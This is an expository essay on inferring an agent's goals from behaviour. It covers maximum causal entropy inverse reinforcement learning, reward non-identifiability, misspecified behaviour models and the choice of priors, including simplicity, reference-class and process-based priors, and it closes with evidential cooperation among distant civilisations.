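The 2008 method can make poor predictions when actions have uncertain results. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 0 or toss a fair coin for +5 or −5. Its approximation weights each path by the path's probability times the exponential of its reward. Tossing the coin then has a weight of ½e⁵ + ½e⁻⁵, or about 74, against 1 for the sure reward, so the model predicts that the agent will gamble 99 per cent of the time, almost as if the agent could choose to win. Ziebart and colleagues had assumed that chance would have only a limited effect on behaviour, which is reasonable for a road network.

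Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed this fault by changing the entropy they maximise. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty in each action given only what the agent has seen by then, so later events cannot influence earlier choices. The solution works backwards from the end:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

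π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q is the value of taking action a in state s, V is the value of being in s, and π is the probability of taking that action. The first line sums over possible next states, and the second sums over actions. Replacing the second line with the largest Q would give ordinary optimal planning. As written, the model describes a planner who usually takes the better action but sometimes takes a worse one. In the coin example, both options now have a value of 0, and the agent gambles half the time.

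The causal version has a guarantee like the one for the forecasting game. It has the lowest worst-case logarithmic loss of any method that predicts the agent's actions one at a time, provided that the feature averages are right and the forecaster knows how the environment responds.

The formula also depends on the size of the rewards, because larger differences in reward make the agent more consistent. The observer's invented figures fit the formula if a helpful stranger values returning a glove 2.2 more than keeping it, an indifferent one values both equally, and a harmful one values returning it 0.85 less. Doubling these differences leaves each stranger's order of preference the same, but the probabilities of a kind act become 0.99, 0.50 and 0.16. For the even-handed observer, seeing one kind act then raises the value of trust to +5.37 instead of +3.82.

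MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, when they tried to measure how far a system acts as if it had a given goal. They consider every level of competence an agent could have and use whichever predicts the behaviour best. For a mouse that runs towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best fit gives odds of 4 to 1 that it will do so, however the value of cheese is scaled. Estimating competence this way requires more behaviour than an observer has after seeing one returned glove.

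The data also cannot show why the agent is inconsistent. Economists have long used a model in which people always choose what they like best, but their tastes have a random part that nobody else can see. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that a standard version of this model and maximum causal entropy give identical probabilities for everything an observer could record. If a stranger keeps the glove one time in ten, she may have slipped that time, or she may have preferred to keep it.

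### Near-duplicate actions

Maximum entropy over paths treats paths with equal reward as equally likely, so it needs a list of paths, which brings back the problems with lists of goals. Ziebart and colleagues discuss a driver with three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turn. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. A rival model that divides the probability at each junction gives one half to the route that starts separately and one quarter to each of the other two. Ziebart and colleagues count this against the rival, partly because its probabilities change when the driver makes the same trip in reverse. But if the two routes that start together are almost the same, the rival's probabilities may be closer to what drivers do.

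In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) make this complaint about the exponential model in general. Suppose someone is equally happy to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. If the options include one path on each side, the model predicts left half the time. If they include three nearly identical paths on the right, the prediction for left drops to a quarter. This problem is hard to avoid with real movements, because paths vary continuously and similar paths are much more numerous in some regions than in others.

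Their remedy is to divide each path's weight by how much it resembles the whole set of paths:

P(path) ∝ exp(reward of path) / (total similarity of path to all paths)

Three identical paths then share the weight of one path. This amounts to a reference measure over actions, and it serves the same purpose as giving robbery and sabotage half a unit of weight each.

Bobu and colleagues tested the new model by asking 80 people online to choose a route across a small grid. Some saw two mirror-image routes around an obstacle (plus a bad one, to check that they were paying attention), and 47.5 per cent chose the left one. Others also saw two more routes on the right, similar to the one already there. The exponential model predicted that 23 per cent of this group would go left, and the new model predicted 47.5 per cent. The actual figure was 41 per cent, which differs significantly from the first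 prediction but not from the second. This group had only 37 people, too few to show whether similar routes draw no extra choices or just a few.

The same fault can distort what the observer learns about goals. Suppose she lists two ways of not returning a glove, pocketing it and throwing it away, and the stranger values them equally. Under the exponential model, the probabilities of a kind act become 0.82, 0.33 and 0.18, and after one such act trust is worth +5.08 to the even-handed observer. If she lists two ways of returning the glove and one of keeping it, trust is worth +2.66. Treating duplicates as one option restores the value to +3.82 in both cases.

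Whether the remedy improves inference depends on how people choose. In simulations by Bobu and colleagues, each model recovered goals better when the simulated people followed that model. The researchers also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee, for example while keeping it away from a laptop. They then inferred each person's preferences several times, using a different random sample of alternative paths each time. With small samples, the new model's answers from one person's demonstration varied less in most of the tasks. When all 12 demonstrations were pooled, the old model's answers varied less. The researchers couldn't check whether the steadier answers were right, because they didn't know the participants' true goals.

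Someone also has to decide what makes two paths similar. Bobu and colleagues choose a set of features and specify how quickly similarity fades with distance. The observer would have to decide whether handing back a glove and leaving it on a wall are one act or two. This is easier than listing goals, because she can watch how people choose between acts.

### Goals that produce the same behaviour

Even with the right behaviour model and unlimited data, some goals remain indistinguishable. For maximum causal entropy the result is exact. Kang presents it in a form that goes back to the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002: in a given environment, two reward functions r and r′ produce the same behaviour if and only if

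r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s, a) Φ(s′)

for some function Φ of the state, where γ is the discount on later rewards. The change adds Φ(s) to the value of every action available in state s. Since it raises them all equally, the agent's choice between them stays the same.

For example, suppose one stranger carries the observer's bags because she enjoys helping, which gives her an immediate reward of 1.8. Another gets nothing from carrying bags but will be thanked in the next step, which gives her a reward of 2, or 1.8 after a discount of 0.9. Setting Φ to −2 for the state of being thanked, and 0 elsewhere, turns the second reward function into the first. If walking on is worth 0, both strangers carry the bags 86 per cent of the time, so the observer can't tell them apart however many times they choose.

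Where nobody says thank you, the first stranger still carries the bags 86 per cent of the time and the second only 50. An observer who started with equal probabilities for the two motives would predict 68 per cent, and one who thought love of thanks was nine times as likely as the other motive would predict 54. Seeing the stranger help and be thanked, however often, would not change either prediction. The observers can start to learn her motive once they see her somewhere without thanks.

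Economists usually identify the reward function by fixing the reward of one action in every state. In a well-known study of bus maintenance, for instance, the model fixes the payoff from replacing an engine in advance. Kang shows that this determines the rest of the reward function. The ratio of two actions' probabilities gives the difference between their values. The action with the known reward then makes it possible to recover the values themselves, and subtracting the value of future rewards leaves the immediate rewards.

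Kang calls this assumption a normalisation, and it is harmless for describing behaviour in one environment. It would be a substantive claim about the stranger, though. If the observer sets the reward for standing there to zero in every state, including the one where the stranger is being thanked, she has ruled out that the stranger loves being thanked.

More powerful algorithms don't remove the ambiguity either. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method from 2017, trains a classifier to tell an expert's behaviour from an imitator's and tries to separate the expert's lasting reward from the value of what comes next. Kang shows that, at best, the classifier recovers the log probability of each action, which anyone who knew the expert's behaviour would already have. Extracting the reward from it requires further conditions, including that the reward depends only on the state and that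 the environment is deterministic.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies a standard form of the method in which reward is a weighted sum of features. It proves that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed trajectories. But its error measure counts differences in the weights very little if they hardly affect behaviour. The observer can therefore quickly learn what behaviour reveals about the stranger's goal, and for the rest she still has only her prior.

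This follows from Bayes' rule. As *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes, two theories that make the same predictions keep the same relative probability whatever the data. That is harmless in physics, where either theory will do for prediction, but it can matter a great deal to the observer, because two goals that have looked the same so far may lead to different treatment once she trusts the stranger.

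### Goals and mistakes

So far the observer has known how the stranger turns goals into actions. If she has to learn that from behaviour as well, inferring the goals becomes much harder. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and stupidity. An observer who knows the whole policy has to split it into R and p.

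Any reward function fits any policy, because the planner may ignore the reward. A stranger who has returned a hundred gloves might want to steal them but be very bad at stealing. Watching her in more situations doesn't help, since the planner can explain whatever she does there too. Armstrong and Mindermann add that however somebody tries to serve her preferences, some reward function fits her behaviour and makes the attempt at least half as bad as the worst possible attempt.

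The obvious answer is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function together, and find three absurd explanations that are about as short as any:

- The person has no preferences, and the planner simply lists what she does.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and always does what she wants.
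- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and always does what she least wants.

They also show that reversing both the goal and the planner in any sensible explanation gives another explanation of nearly the same length. MacDermott and colleagues' measure also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. By design, it scores a mouse that always runs from the cheese as high as one that always runs to it.

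The proof shows only that the absurd explanations are simple. Armstrong and Mindermann give informal reasons to think the true one is longer, but this is a conjecture. A true account of a person would have to include the strength of each of her biases. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and nobody has yet found a simple rule for inferring goals from behaviour.

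Critics have replied that these reasons show only that the true explanation is complex, and human behaviour is complex too. The shortest program for a person's behaviour may contain her goals and her way of pursuing them, in which case the absurd explanations would be longer. Armstrong answers that a true account must include facts about bias that the behaviour alone doesn't settle, so it must be longer than a bare description of the behaviour. Neither side has a proof, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the lengths.

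The argument about opposites doesn't depend on that conjecture, but explanations of "nearly the same length" can still have very different prior probabilities. If the reversed explanation needs ten more binary digits, a count of programs like Byrnes's makes it 1,024 times less likely from the start. The theorem doesn't establish whether it needs any more, and the number depends on the programming language. Observing behaviour will never change the starting odds, whatever they are.

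How much this matters depends on what the observer wants to do. If she is deciding whether to trust a stranger, a would-be thief who always returns gloves by mistake, and always will, is as safe to trust as a friend. The swindler is dangerous because she plans well and will behave differently when it suits her. But an observer who wants to do the stranger a favour has to know what the stranger likes, and will do harm if she mistakes a goal for its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann are mainly concerned with machines that learn what people want in order to provide it.

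Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few normative assumptions, with enough data, would be sufficient to infer people's goals. These are assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour. People must share some of them, because they judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree. One candidate is that people usually get nearer to what they want. This assumption excludes the hopeless thief but not the swindler, and it could not have come from maximum entropy.

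### When the behaviour model is wrong

In practice, the assumed model of behaviour is never quite right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. They first show that when actions vary continuously, for any assumed model and any set of observations, there is a true way of behaving that is arbitrarily close to the model but makes the squared error in the inferred reward more than half the largest possible.

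The proof works by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data and almost nowhere else. Real people are unlikely to deviate from a model in such a pattern. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition, which in rough terms says that raising the reward for something never makes a person less inclined to choose it. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. They then prove that

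expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the behaviour model

where c measures how sharply the probability of the observed behaviour peaks as the reward varies. In their experiments with simple grids and a game about landing a spacecraft, using both simulated biases and real players, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

This is reassuring about people whose behaviour responds to their goals. But the proof requires c to be above zero, and c is zero for a perfect swindler, whose public behaviour is the same whatever she wants. If c is small, even a slight error in the model may matter a great deal. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would identify the reward if the model were right, so their result does not cover the stranger who likes to be thanked.

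Systematic mistakes are more harmful than random ones. A friend who is late once may have been unlucky, and a model that includes noise can allow for that. If she is late twenty times because she always underestimates the traffic, the same model will lead us to conclude that she doesn't mind being late. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists several such mismatches between a model's assumptions and how people behave. Most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, but experiments suggest that neither is true.

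Skalse and Abate work out exactly which departures from each of the three common behaviour models leave the inferences sound. Of the few earlier studies they review, one found that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that these errors shrink as the models improve. Another found that being wrong about which options a person was choosing between can be catastrophic in some cases. That mistake is easy to make when some actions are near-duplicates. Learning the behaviour model from data instead has proved difficult in practice.

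More data doesn't correct a wrong model and may make its user more confident. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's fast rates hold even when the model is wrong, but the weights then converge on the reward that best fits the behaviour within the model, and that reward may not be the person's own. In the example, an observer who believes that harm always shows in behaviour values trust at about +9.4 after five kind acts. If harmful strangers in fact hide their goals, the right figure is +0.03 or −3.26, depending on her prior.

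She can protect herself by giving some probability to each behaviour model. Suppose she thinks one in ten harmful strangers hides their goal perfectly, and the other harmful ones act kindly with probability 0.3. After five kind acts, trust is worth +7.80 with the even prior and +6.33 with the suspicious one. Further kind acts can never raise these values above +8.18 and +6.67, because the stranger might still be one who hides their goal.

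The two observers therefore never fully agree, but both trust the stranger, so the difference between their priors no longer matters. It matters again only if they think that more than half of harmful strangers hide their goals this well. They can investigate whether that is true of the strangers they meet by finding out how past swindlers acted before they defrauded their victims.

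## Comparing the estimate with those from other priors

To find out whether her prior is material, an observer can keep the payoffs, the evidence and the behaviour model fixed, put a rival prior in place of her own, and see whether the best action changes. Before she has seen any behaviour, trusting beats refusing exactly when

P(help) + P(ignore)/10 > P(harm)

and equal thirds only just satisfy this.

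The test's value depends on which alternative priors she tries. A prior that makes harm certain always reverses the decision, but she can disregard it unless someone has a reason for it. A simplicity prior gives more probability to goals with shorter descriptions. A reference-class prior sets each goal's probability to its frequency in some group the agent belongs to. The Jeffreys prior is another alternative, but it requires a goal that varies by degree. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration, except for the equal thirds.

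| Prior | Help, ignore, harm | No evidence | After one kind act | After one kind act, if harm hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | +0.33 | +3.82 | +0.22 |
| Simplicity, first language | 2/7, 4/7, 1/7 | +2.00 | +4.15 | +2.34 |
| Simplicity, second language | 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | −4.00 | −0.65 | −4.73 |
| Reference class | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | +4.40 | +6.47 | +5.14 |

Only the second simplicity prior leads to a refusal. If harmful strangers are less kind than helpful ones, a second kind act raises the estimate from that prior to +2.99, and all four observers trust the stranger. If harmful strangers hide their goals, the disagreement is permanent.

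### Simplicity and the language of description

A simplicity prior gives each goal a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length of the goal's shortest description in zeros and ones, so each extra digit halves the weight. If the shortest descriptions are 0 for ignoring, 10 for helping and 110 for harming, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Dividing these by their total gives the probabilities in the second row of the table, and with those probabilities trust is worth +2.0.

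Another language might use 0 for harming, 10 for ignoring and 110 for helping, which makes trust worth −4.0. Neither language is clearly wrong. In the first, leaving people alone is the default, and harming could be written as helping with a sign for "reverse" in front. The second might suit someone who mostly describes fights.

A simplicity prior, which gives a goal with an L-bit name a weight of 2^(−L), has two advantages over equal probabilities. It can cover an infinite list of goals, because the weights still have a finite total. It can also keep a goal's total weight the same when the goal is split into parts. If harm is named 110 and is split into robbery (1100) and sabotage (1101), each part has a weight of 1/16 and the total stays at 1/8. This works only if the names of the parts extend the name of the whole, and a language with a shorter name for robbery would raise the total. Simplicity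 and maximum entropy are not strictly alternatives, because an observer who uses 2^(−L) as her reference measure and has no constraints gets the simplicity prior by maximising relative entropy.

Defenders of simplicity often appeal to the invariance theorem, which limits how far two languages can disagree. It applies to languages in which one can write any computer program. For any two of them, U and V, there is a constant c such that

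|L_U(x) − L_V(x)| ≤ c

for every x. To prove it, one writes a program in U that interprets V. Putting this program in front of any description in V makes a description in U, so the shortest description in U is longer by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with U and V exchanged.

The constant c is the same for every goal, however complicated, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is small. Anyone can design a language that describes a favourite goal in a single digit. The odds between two goals can differ by a factor of up to 2^(2c), since changing the language may lengthen one description by c digits and shorten the other by c. In the example, one more digit for help and two fewer for harm moved the odds from 2 to 1 in favour of help to 4 to 1 against. Even an interpreter of 100 digits, which would be remarkably short, would allow the odds to differ by a factor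 of 2^200.

Evidence can make up for this. If harm shows in behaviour, each kind act triples the odds of help against harm, so 64 kind acts outweigh a handicap of 100 binary digits. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a more general guarantee, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. If someone predicts behaviour with a simplicity-weighted mixture of all computable explanations, their total logarithmic loss exceeds that of the true explanation by at most the length of that explanation in binary digits. The guarantee covers only predictions of behaviour, so it doesn't help in choosing between goals that produce the same behaviour.

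### Whether the system has a goal at all

Orseau and colleagues wanted to decide whether a system is better described as an agent or as what they call a device. They took the distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that people explain some things mechanically and others by beliefs and desires. A device description specifies the output for each input, while an agent description specifies the system's goal, and the observer works out the behaviour by planning towards it. Orseau and colleagues give each kind of description a probability of one half and update with Bayes' rule.

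Dennett's examples show how simplicity can favor describing a system by its goals or by its mechanism. Newtonian physics is the simpler description of a falling stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground would still require explaining why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A mechanical description of the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo requires a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

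This is hard to make exact because a program for a device can contain a planner, so a device description never has to be longer than the agent description plus the planner. One remedy is to penalise computing time as well as length. But the time penalty then counts planning only in device descriptions, and almost everything may look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest a weight such as 2^(−2L) for goals. For the stranger, this would change the two simplicity estimates from +2.0 and −4.0 to +2.2 and −7.0. The observer also has to choose the size of the penalty.

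Orseau and colleagues propose a simplicity prior over goals but do not use it in their experiments. In these, a triangle moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. Each possible goal is to reach a particular balloon, and each has a weight of one quarter. The competing device reacts only to its last move and what is in the square ahead.

| Movement of the triangle | Favoured description | Probability of the other description |
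|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | A few in a billion |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 1 in 1,000 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 1 in 100,000 |
| At random for 100 steps | Device | 8 in 100 |

A different prior over the balloons would rarely have changed these conclusions. For the straight run, the weight of the magenta balloon would have to fall from 1/4 to about 1/3,800 before the device description predicted the path as well as the agent description. The behaviour model mattered far more. On one path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description predicts this path about a trillion times better than the agent description if agents must keep a single goal, but about 700 trillion times worse if they may occasionally switch goals.

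### Choosing a reference class

A reference-class prior assigns probabilities by counting cases instead of by description length. If half the people in a town would help a stranger, 40 per cent would ignore her and 10 per cent would harm her, trust is worth +4.4. An observer who imposed all three shares as constraints would get the same prior from maximum entropy, because only that distribution satisfies them.

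The trouble is that everyone belongs to many classes. Suppose the stranger walks up to the observer at a railway station.

| Class | Help, ignore, harm | Value of trusting |
|---|---|---|
| People in this town | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | +4.40 |
| People who walk up to travellers at this station | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | −1.80 |
| People who do so in railway uniform | 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | +7.65 |

All three sets of frequencies could be accurate. A narrower class uses more of what the observer knows, which is a good reason to prefer it. But it also contains fewer people, and the narrowest class contains only the stranger. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. The observer must still decide what counts as reliable, and the advice doesn't determine which class to use when two overlap and neither contains the other.

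She can also combine a wide class with a narrow one. Suppose she has records of only four people who approached travellers late at night, of whom one helped and three did harm. She could treat the figures for the town as if they were m further cases. Trust is then worth

(4.4m − 20) / (m + 4)

which is +1.71 if m is 10 and −1.87 if m is 2. The decision changes at about 4.5. So the observer doesn't need an exact value for m, but she does need a view on whether what she knows about the whole town is worth more or less than about five late-night encounters.

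### Working from the process that produced the agent

One way to choose between classes is to ask how the stranger came to be there with her goal. A process-based prior multiplies how often each goal arises by the chance that an agent with that goal passes through whatever selects among them.

Suppose goals in the town are distributed as in the first row (0.5, 0.4 and 0.1), but harmful people are ten times as likely as anyone else to approach a traveller. The weights become 0.5, 0.4 and 1.0, and trust is worth −2.42. The decision changes when harmful people are 5.4 times as likely to approach. The observer may find this ratio easier to judge than the prior. It is probably close to one if she picked the stranger out of the crowd to ask for directions, but it could be much higher if the stranger approached her.

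Selection can also work in her favour. If a village starts with equal numbers of each kind of person, and each year drives out half of those who mean harm and a tenth of those who ignore others, then after three years trusting a villager is worth +5.11. If harmful villagers hide their intent well enough that they are driven out no faster than the indifferent ones, the value is only +1.40. This calculation still uses the old prior, because it assumes the village began with equal thirds. Stronger selection makes that assumption matter less, as long as the process selects on people's goals and not just on how they appear.

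For an agent shaped by training, the corresponding weight on a goal is the chance that training ends with that goal. This depends on where training started, which changes it makes easily, and the score each goal earns. Scherlis and Belrose's measurements of trained networks are a step towards such a prior, although they concern behaviour rather than the goals behind it.

### Priors that favour small rewards

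Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour often use a prior centred on zero, under which an agent probably has no strong feelings about most things. An observer using this prior might put 80 per cent on the agent ignoring her and 10 per cent each on help and harm. Trust is then worth +0.80, so she trusts the agent, as she would if she gave each outcome a probability of one third. The choice of prior changes her decision if the loss from harm is 12 instead of 10, because trust is then worth −0.33 with equal thirds and +0.60 with the prior centred on zero.

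Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, defend a zero-centred prior, arguing that it is safer to assume no incentive in places an agent never visits than to imagine one. They try to separate what an agent wants for itself from its altruism, the weight it gives to others' welfare relative to its own. Their prior for altruism is uniform from −5 to 5. This gives a 40 per cent chance that an agent cares more about harming others than about its own welfare, even though a uniform prior sounds neutral.

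Giving the true goals a low prior probability did little harm when there was enough evidence of the right kind. In a simulated kitchen, three slightly antisocial chefs worked in pairs. Their true altruism lay between −0.25 and 0, a range to which the prior gives only 2.5 per cent probability. The best method estimated altruism from 1,000 recorded runs covering all three pairs with an error of 0.008, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. The error was 0.076 when all the runs came from a single pair. Seeing the same chef with different partners helps because a motive that explains the chef's behaviour with one partner may fail to explain it with another.

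Villin and Dimitrakakis also varied the reward prior, in randomly generated games. Their estimates of both rewards and altruism were worse when the prior was very narrow or very wide. With a nearly uniform prior, the estimates of rewards were no better than random guesses. This may not count against choosing the most spread-out distribution, because the problem was probably in the computation. The prior applies to a parameter that a formula converts into a reward between 0 and 1. If the parameter is uniform over its permitted range, the reward has only a 24 per cent chance of lying between 0.1 and 0.9. The true rewards in these games were all 0 or 1, so such a prior should have suited them. Villin and Dimitrakakis also say that their sampling method converges quickly when the prior is a Gaussian that isn't too weak. In the tests they describe, the prior over altruism was always uniform.

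Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state their reward priors in full. In 100 small grid worlds, they drew the true rewards from a normal distribution and used the same distribution as the prior. Their 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward 90 per cent of the time, which is good evidence that the method calculates correctly when the prior is right, but can't show what happens when it is wrong. The choice of prior matters in these grids because the demonstrations could cover at most 25 of the 64 squares, and the prior has a large influence on the rest. For a game about landing a spacecraft and another about driving, they set the initial spread of the prior to 50 and 1 respectively, roughly matching the size of the rewards in each, but an observer of a real stranger would not have this information.

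Bajgar and colleagues tested what happens when the method assumes the wrong degree of reliability in the expert, and found it safer to underestimate reliability slightly than to overestimate it. They report no similar test of the reward prior, and Orseau and colleagues report none for the weights on their balloons. Among these papers, only Villin and Dimitrakakis measure how much the reward prior matters, though so few papers can't represent the whole field.

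A prior can also exclude goals altogether. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, assume that a demonstrator is trying to reach one particular state, and infer which one from

posterior(goal) ∝ prior(goal) × exp(reward along the path) / Z

where Z is larger for goals that are easy to reach. Dividing by it matters because someone who walks through the only exit of a station has given little evidence of wanting to be in the doorway. The restriction makes inference much easier, and the method also did well on some tasks that aren't tied to a single state. But someone who wants to avoid a place, or to keep moving, has a goal that is not on the list. The method then has to describe her by the nearest goal that is, and varying the probabilities on the list would not reveal the omission.

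### Civilisations nobody can observe

Sometimes there will never be any behaviour to learn from, as in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) develops this idea from a game in which twenty people who think alike each choose between adding $2 to everyone else's winnings and adding $5 to their own. If all choose selfishly, they get $5 each, and if all cooperate, they get $38 each. Nobody's choice affects anyone else's, but because they think alike, a player who cooperates has evidence that the others will too. The paper applies this reasoning to a universe large enough to contain many civilisations that can never contact one another. If some of their members reason as we do, then our taking their values into account is evidence that they take ours into account. Some decision theorists reject this reasoning,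 but anyone who accepts it has to estimate what those civilisations value without ever seeing what they do.

An even prior over all conceivable values would be of little use. If a civilisation were as likely to want a thing as to want its opposite, as with Gallow's random desires, producing that thing would have an expected benefit of zero. Oesterheld notes that some actual values nearly cancel out in this way. Many people love a particular country or religion and many others dislike it, so promoting it may not increase the total benefit.

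Oesterheld proposes two ways to do better. The first, in effect a reference-class prior, is to study the values of people on Earth who accept this kind of cooperation, or of humans in general, since so few people accept it. Only their values about distant events matter, because everything we do happens far from the civilisations concerned. Some psychological studies suggest that people judging a future society care mostly about whether its members are caring and moral, though Oesterheld treats this as tentative. He also worries that the first people to take up an idea are unusual, just as a survey of computer users in 1970 would have been a poor guide to computer users today.

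The second way is to study the processes that produce values, such as biological evolution, cultural evolution and the creation of artificial intelligence. Oesterheld expects it to be easier to combine this with the first way, by starting with a human value and asking whether evolution would tend to produce it elsewhere. If so, the value is probably common, and if it looks like an accident of our history, it is probably rare. He warns that it is easy to invent a story in which evolution favours whatever humans happen to value. Civilisations that destroy themselves early or never leave their planet should count for less, since they have less influence.

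How precise the estimate has to be depends on how values are distributed. A slightly wrong guess may benefit nobody if values form small clusters with gaps between them, but if they fill one compact region, it only means helping slightly different civilisations than intended. Oesterheld suspects that many gaps between human clusters are accidents of history, which other civilisations would fill in a large enough universe. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a Center on Long-Term Risk post about the same idea under an older name, adds that a fair compromise should reflect how common each value is among those who cooperate, which is different from how well known the value is. Simple theories such as utilitarianism are probably familiar to many civilisations and parochial values to few, so someone who relies on whichever values come to mind will overcount the simple ones.

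Oesterheld argues that some actions require very little knowledge of others' values. He is replying to the objection that, with so much uncertainty, we should simply pursue our own. We can make it more likely that later, better-informed agents, including AI systems, will work out what others value and cooperate with them. We can also favour concerns that probably recur in many places, such as concern for the preferences of others, over attachment to a particular tribe.

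Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, shows how far the estimated values affect such a decision. He compares benefiting our own values by x units with benefiting the values of a randomly chosen civilisation by one unit. For each civilisation, v measures how much its values overlap with ours, from 0 to 1, and f is the average of v. Without ECL, one unit for a random civilisation is worth f to us. With ECL, we also count the civilisations likely to choose as we do. One that benefits itself gives us xv, and one that benefits a random civilisation gives us f. Adding these up multiplies the worth of helping a random civilisation by

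1 + (b/a) × (1 − f)/f

Here a and b are averages of how strongly our choice is evidence about the choices of others. The average a gives more weight to civilisations that share our values, and b gives more weight to those that don't.

Finnveden thinks there is a one-third chance that we will settle on fairly simple values, with an overlap of 1/3, and a two-thirds chance of complex ones, with an overlap of 10 per cent. This makes f about 18 per cent. He guesses that b/a is 1/3, which gives a multiplier of about 2.5. He calls these "pretty wild guesses" and expects that more thought would lead him to a multiplier between 1.5 and 10. Even with b/a fixed at 1/3, the multiplier depends heavily on f.

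| Average overlap, f | Multiplier | Worth of one unit for a random civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.7 | 0.56 |
| 0.18 | 2.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 34 | 0.34 |

The multiplier varies twentyfold, but the worth of the unit, which determines whether we should help the random civilisation, varies much less. We should help it in every row if we could instead gain only 0.2 units for our own values, but only in the first row if we could gain 0.5.

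The average overlap, f, is not enough to settle the question. An f of 1/3 could mean that a third of civilisations share our values completely and the others not at all, or that every civilisation shares a third of our values. In the first case, if our choice gives three times as much evidence about the civilisations that share our values as about the others, b/a is 1/3 and a unit for a random civilisation is worth 0.56 units for ourselves. In the second case, all civilisations have the same weight in both averages, so a equals b, the multiplier is 3, and a unit for a random civilisation is worth as much as a unit for ourselves. Someone choosing between 0.8 units for her own values and one unit for a random civilisation should take the 0.8 units in the first case and help the random civilisation in the second.

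## Justifying one prior, or deciding with several

When rival priors lead to different decisions, an observer needs either a reason to prefer one or a way to decide using several. The reasons vary widely in strength, since some rest on facts about the agent or a prior's past record and others only on a wish to avoid large errors.

### Knowing where the goal came from

Equal thirds are easiest to defend when a random process gave each goal an equal chance. Suppose the stranger is an actor in an experiment who drew one of three slips from a hat, marked "help", "ignore" and "harm". The observer then has the same kind of knowledge as someone who has inspected a die. The slips also determine which goals count as separate possibilities. If the experimenter had replaced the "harm" slip with one for robbery and another for sabotage, the chance of harm would be one half, and the observer would be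 right to refuse.

An ordinary stranger hasn't drawn a slip, and having no evidence about the stranger's goals is a weaker reason to treat them as equally likely. Gallow (2022), in *Indifference to anti-Humean chances*, distinguishes a weaker principle of indifference from a stronger one. Under the weaker principle, a person should give equal credence (degree of belief) to possibilities that her evidence treats symmetrically. The stronger principle adds that, without evidence, every possibility she recognises is symmetrical with every other. Keynes and the philosopher Roger White are among those who defend the weaker one. It gives each of the actor's three possible goals a credence of one third, but for an ordinary stranger the observer would first have to show that her evidence treats the goals symmetrically. She can't rely instead on the rule that credences should match known chances, since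 Wroński, Gyenis and Cocchiaro (2025) argue that this rule does not imply indifference.

More often, an observer knows something about a process that favors some goals over others. In the village that drives out harmful people, if the original villagers were split equally among helping, harming and ignoring others, trusting a villager is worth +0.33 before any selection and +5.11 after three years. If half of the original villagers meant harm and the rest were evenly split between helping and ignoring, the values are −2.25 and +4.16. Trusting a villager has a positive value under both priors after three years, so the choice between them no longer affects whether trust is worthwhile.

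People can invent a process to suit the prior they already have, as Oesterheld warned about evolutionary stories. The observer can guard against this by looking for the process's other effects. For example, if the village drives out harmful people, somebody should remember them leaving.

### Predicting agents with known goals

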